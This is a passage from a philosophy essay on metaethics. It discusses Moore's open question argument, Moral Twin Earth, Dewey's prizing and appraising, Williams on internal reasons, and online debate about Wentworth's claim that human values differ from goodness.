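Moore thought that every other definition would fail in the same way, and concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define, like yellow. Perry objected that people rarely disagree about which things are yellow, but constantly disagree about which things are good. He also rejected premise 1, arguing that people use words loosely, so a correct definition of anything complicated will include parts they did not have in mind, and they may well wonder whether it is correct. Lewis could defend his own definition in the same way.

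Another reply rejects premise 4. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. Bloomfield (2003), in *The Rules of "Goodness"*, describes how philosophers known as the Cornell realists applied this idea to morality. People referred to this substance as "water" long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, and "good" might likewise refer to a natural property that people have yet to identify.

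Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons responded with an imaginary planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" to praise things and to decide what to do, as people on Earth do, but a different natural property guides their use of the word. If "good" worked like "water", an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argued about whether lying is good would be talking about two different properties, and so would not really disagree. Yet they seem to disagree. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) connects this argument with Moore's but concludes that it is mistaken, though the paper also gives a pessimistic assessment of one kind of definition of moral terms.

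So Moore's question does not refute every definition of goodness, but anyone who offers one has to explain why people can agree about what everyone involved likes and still disagree about what is good.

A definition of held values escapes Moore's argument because it makes a weaker claim than Perry's. It implies that Marco values the feud but not that the feud is good, so whether the feud is good should remain an open question. Someone could also ask, "Luis wants to want to quit, but does he value quitting?" That question is open too, and it is a fair test of Lewis's account of valuing. If the answer is no, Lewis has described Luis's mind wrongly, but he has not mistaken a fact about Luis's mind for a fact about what is good.

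### Prizing and appraising

John Dewey thought that philosophers exaggerated the gap between what people value and what is good. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he distinguished prizing, which is holding something dear, from appraising, which is judging its worth by considering its causes, its consequences and what must be given up for it. Marco prizes the feud, which is a fact about him, but judging whether it deserves his devotion requires appraisal, and evidence is relevant to that judgment.

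Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat and love it, and people start burning down houses whenever they want roast pork. They prize the pork but have not appraised it, since appraising it would mean comparing it with the price of a house and looking for a cheaper way to cook.

Appraisal can correct a great deal. Marco could add up the money and friends he has lost to the feud and conclude that it wasn't worth it. But he reaches this conclusion by weighing one thing he prizes against others. If he didn't care about the friends, losing them would not count against the feud. Viktor could carefully appraise his hobby, allow for the risk of prison, and decide to continue. Dewey would object to leaving the appraisal to Viktor alone, because his hobby affects other people, who can appraise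 it too. But we still need a norm to explain why their losses should matter to him.

### Whether held values give reasons

One view is that people's values give them reasons, but only relative to the person who holds those values. Bernard Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. His example was a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive from which sound deliberation could lead him to treat her better. Williams thought we can call this man cruel, selfish or brutal, but it is not true that he has a reason to be nicer to her.

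On this view, Viktor has a reason to frighten people and his victims have a reason to stop him. Neither claim implies that his reason is good by anyone else's standards, or that others should respect it.

A second view is that held values give no reasons without a further norm. Warren Quinn imagined a man who feels compelled to turn on every radio he sees. He just wants the radios to be on, and doesn't want to hear music or news. Quinn thought this urge gives him no reason to turn on a radio. A defender of the first view can reply that only what someone really values gives reasons, and that the man doesn't value having the radios on, just as Luis doesn't value smoking.

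Christine Korsgaard's objection is harder to answer. Even "take the means to your ends" is a norm, and she argued that it can't bind anyone unless something also makes the ends worth pursuing. Sharon Street's claim that valuing a thing includes taking oneself to have reasons doesn't meet this objection by itself, because people can take themselves to have reasons that they lack. If Marco values the feud, he takes himself to have a reason to go to the fair, but he could be mistaken. A relativist must add that in this case there is no difference between taking oneself to have a reason and having one. That is a theory of reasons, which a definition of valuing neither includes nor rules out.

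### The sadist and the defence of goodness

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth describes goodness as whatever messages people spread about what others should value, rather than as what people value. Some of these messages, such as "don't steal", help people trust one another. Others, he suspects, spread because they make children easier for parents and teachers to manage. He advises readers to keep the useful messages, drop the rest, and attend to what they actually value. He warns against dropping all the messages at once, giving the example of an imaginary man who does so and ends up friendless, broke or in prison.

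Wentworth's notion of goodness is also descriptive, since it concerns what people tell each other. Moore's question applies to it as easily as to Perry's definition, because a child can know that everyone praises obedience and still ask whether obedience is good. One commenter made the related point that when she calls something good, she is often proposing what the norms should be rather than reporting what they are.

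Wei Dai, who wrote *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) partly in response to this discussion, tested the advice on a hypothetical sadist. Suppose someone loves torturing animals, but his parents and everyone else have taught him it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture is among the sadist's values, and "don't torture animals" belongs only to goodness. It seems to follow that he should obey the rule only when this lets him torture more animals in the long run.

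Wentworth replied that the sadist might have practical reasons to hold back, such as wanting to keep his friends. He then considered a world in which nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, and accepted that these people "should-according-to-their-own-values" do a lot of it. He thought this conclusion was controversial mainly because people want their own values to be universally right.

The hyphenated phrase makes his claim much easier to defend, because the claim is then about what would serve the torturers' values. That is a factual matter, and someone who thinks torture is always wrong can agree with it. Another commenter read Wentworth this way, as explaining how to be effective rather than approving of the sadist. This commenter would want such a person to have only simulated animals to torture, and someone to keep him away from real ones. Wentworth similarly said he would wish a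 sociopath luck in fulfilling his values and also try to stop him.

But Wentworth also tells readers what to do, and he needs more than the hyphenated claim to justify that. In the same discussion, he said that people have to decide what counts as evidence about value, and so what gets them from "is" to "ought". He did not trust socially transmitted messages to do this. Yet Rosa's yearning for something is a fact about what is the case, just as her teachers' praise for it is. If their praise can't establish what she ought to do, her yearning can't either without a norm such as "people ought to pursue what they yearn for".

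Commenters defended goodness on different grounds. One argued that it makes people cooperate when they don't feel like it. He pointed out that people in many societies have thought wars of conquest glorious, and that slavery was common, so feelings alone do not reliably protect others. Wentworth answered that people have also taught one another many things that have nothing to do with cooperation. In a follow-up, he claimed that people can get the good parts of what they were taught without most of the rest. The commenter doubted that most people would cooperate if they stopped listening to moral teaching. Both claims are predictions, and history supports the commenter's doubts about feelings better than it supports any particular moral teaching.

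Another commenter thought it right for a mixture of things to guide action, including ethical principles, laws, commitments, debate and other people's advice. He said that all of these guides need improvement, but that people should improve them from the standpoint the guides themselves provide. He cited Moore and saw no need to reduce "should" to anything else. He admitted that he gave little argument for this position, but it shows that someone can accept every fact Wentworth reports about yearning and still reject his advice.

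Wei Dai's own objection was mostly about confidence. He observed that the standard advice in cryptography is to use established methods, because an amateur's code is very likely to be insecure. He thought Wentworth was spreading an untested theory of ethics to readers who might not examine it carefully. The comparison is imperfect, since ethics has no method that has survived comparable testing, and people have to make decisions in the meantime.

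### Motives without a true morality

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes considers what would follow if there were no true morality. He compares wanting the oppressed to get justice with wanting to sit down after standing too long. Both desires are made of positive valence and come ultimately from innate drives. The absence of a true morality would not be a reason to sit down instead of seeking justice. People would still have to decide what to do, and their desires would still motivate them.

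He supports this with an account of how moral arguments persuade. If someone says that trousers should have an even number of belt loops because an odd number would be bad, the listener has no reason to care. An argument that a policy would bring justice to the oppressed can persuade her because she already finds that idea appealing. On his view, then, people who reason about morality are moved by their own motives, and we can explain why they act without assuming an external moral truth.

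This is a good answer to the fear that without moral facts nobody could care about anything. But it does not show that seeking justice is better than sitting down, or that anyone ought to prefer it. Viktor would also keep his motives if there were no morality. The argument does not show that there is no true morality, either. Byrnes says only that if there is one, independent of human drives and culture, human reflection would arrive at it by a happy coincidence. A realist would have to explain how people could know moral facts, but those facts could exist even if people reasoned their way to something else.

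It also does not follow that a person's motives would stay the same if she stopped believing in moral facts. Perry mentioned someone who condemns theft because he assumes God does, and who would stop condemning it if he learned otherwise. Similarly, a woman might give up her evenings to help prisoners because she thinks morality requires it of everyone. If she became convinced that morality requires nothing, she might carry on out of compassion, or she might stop.
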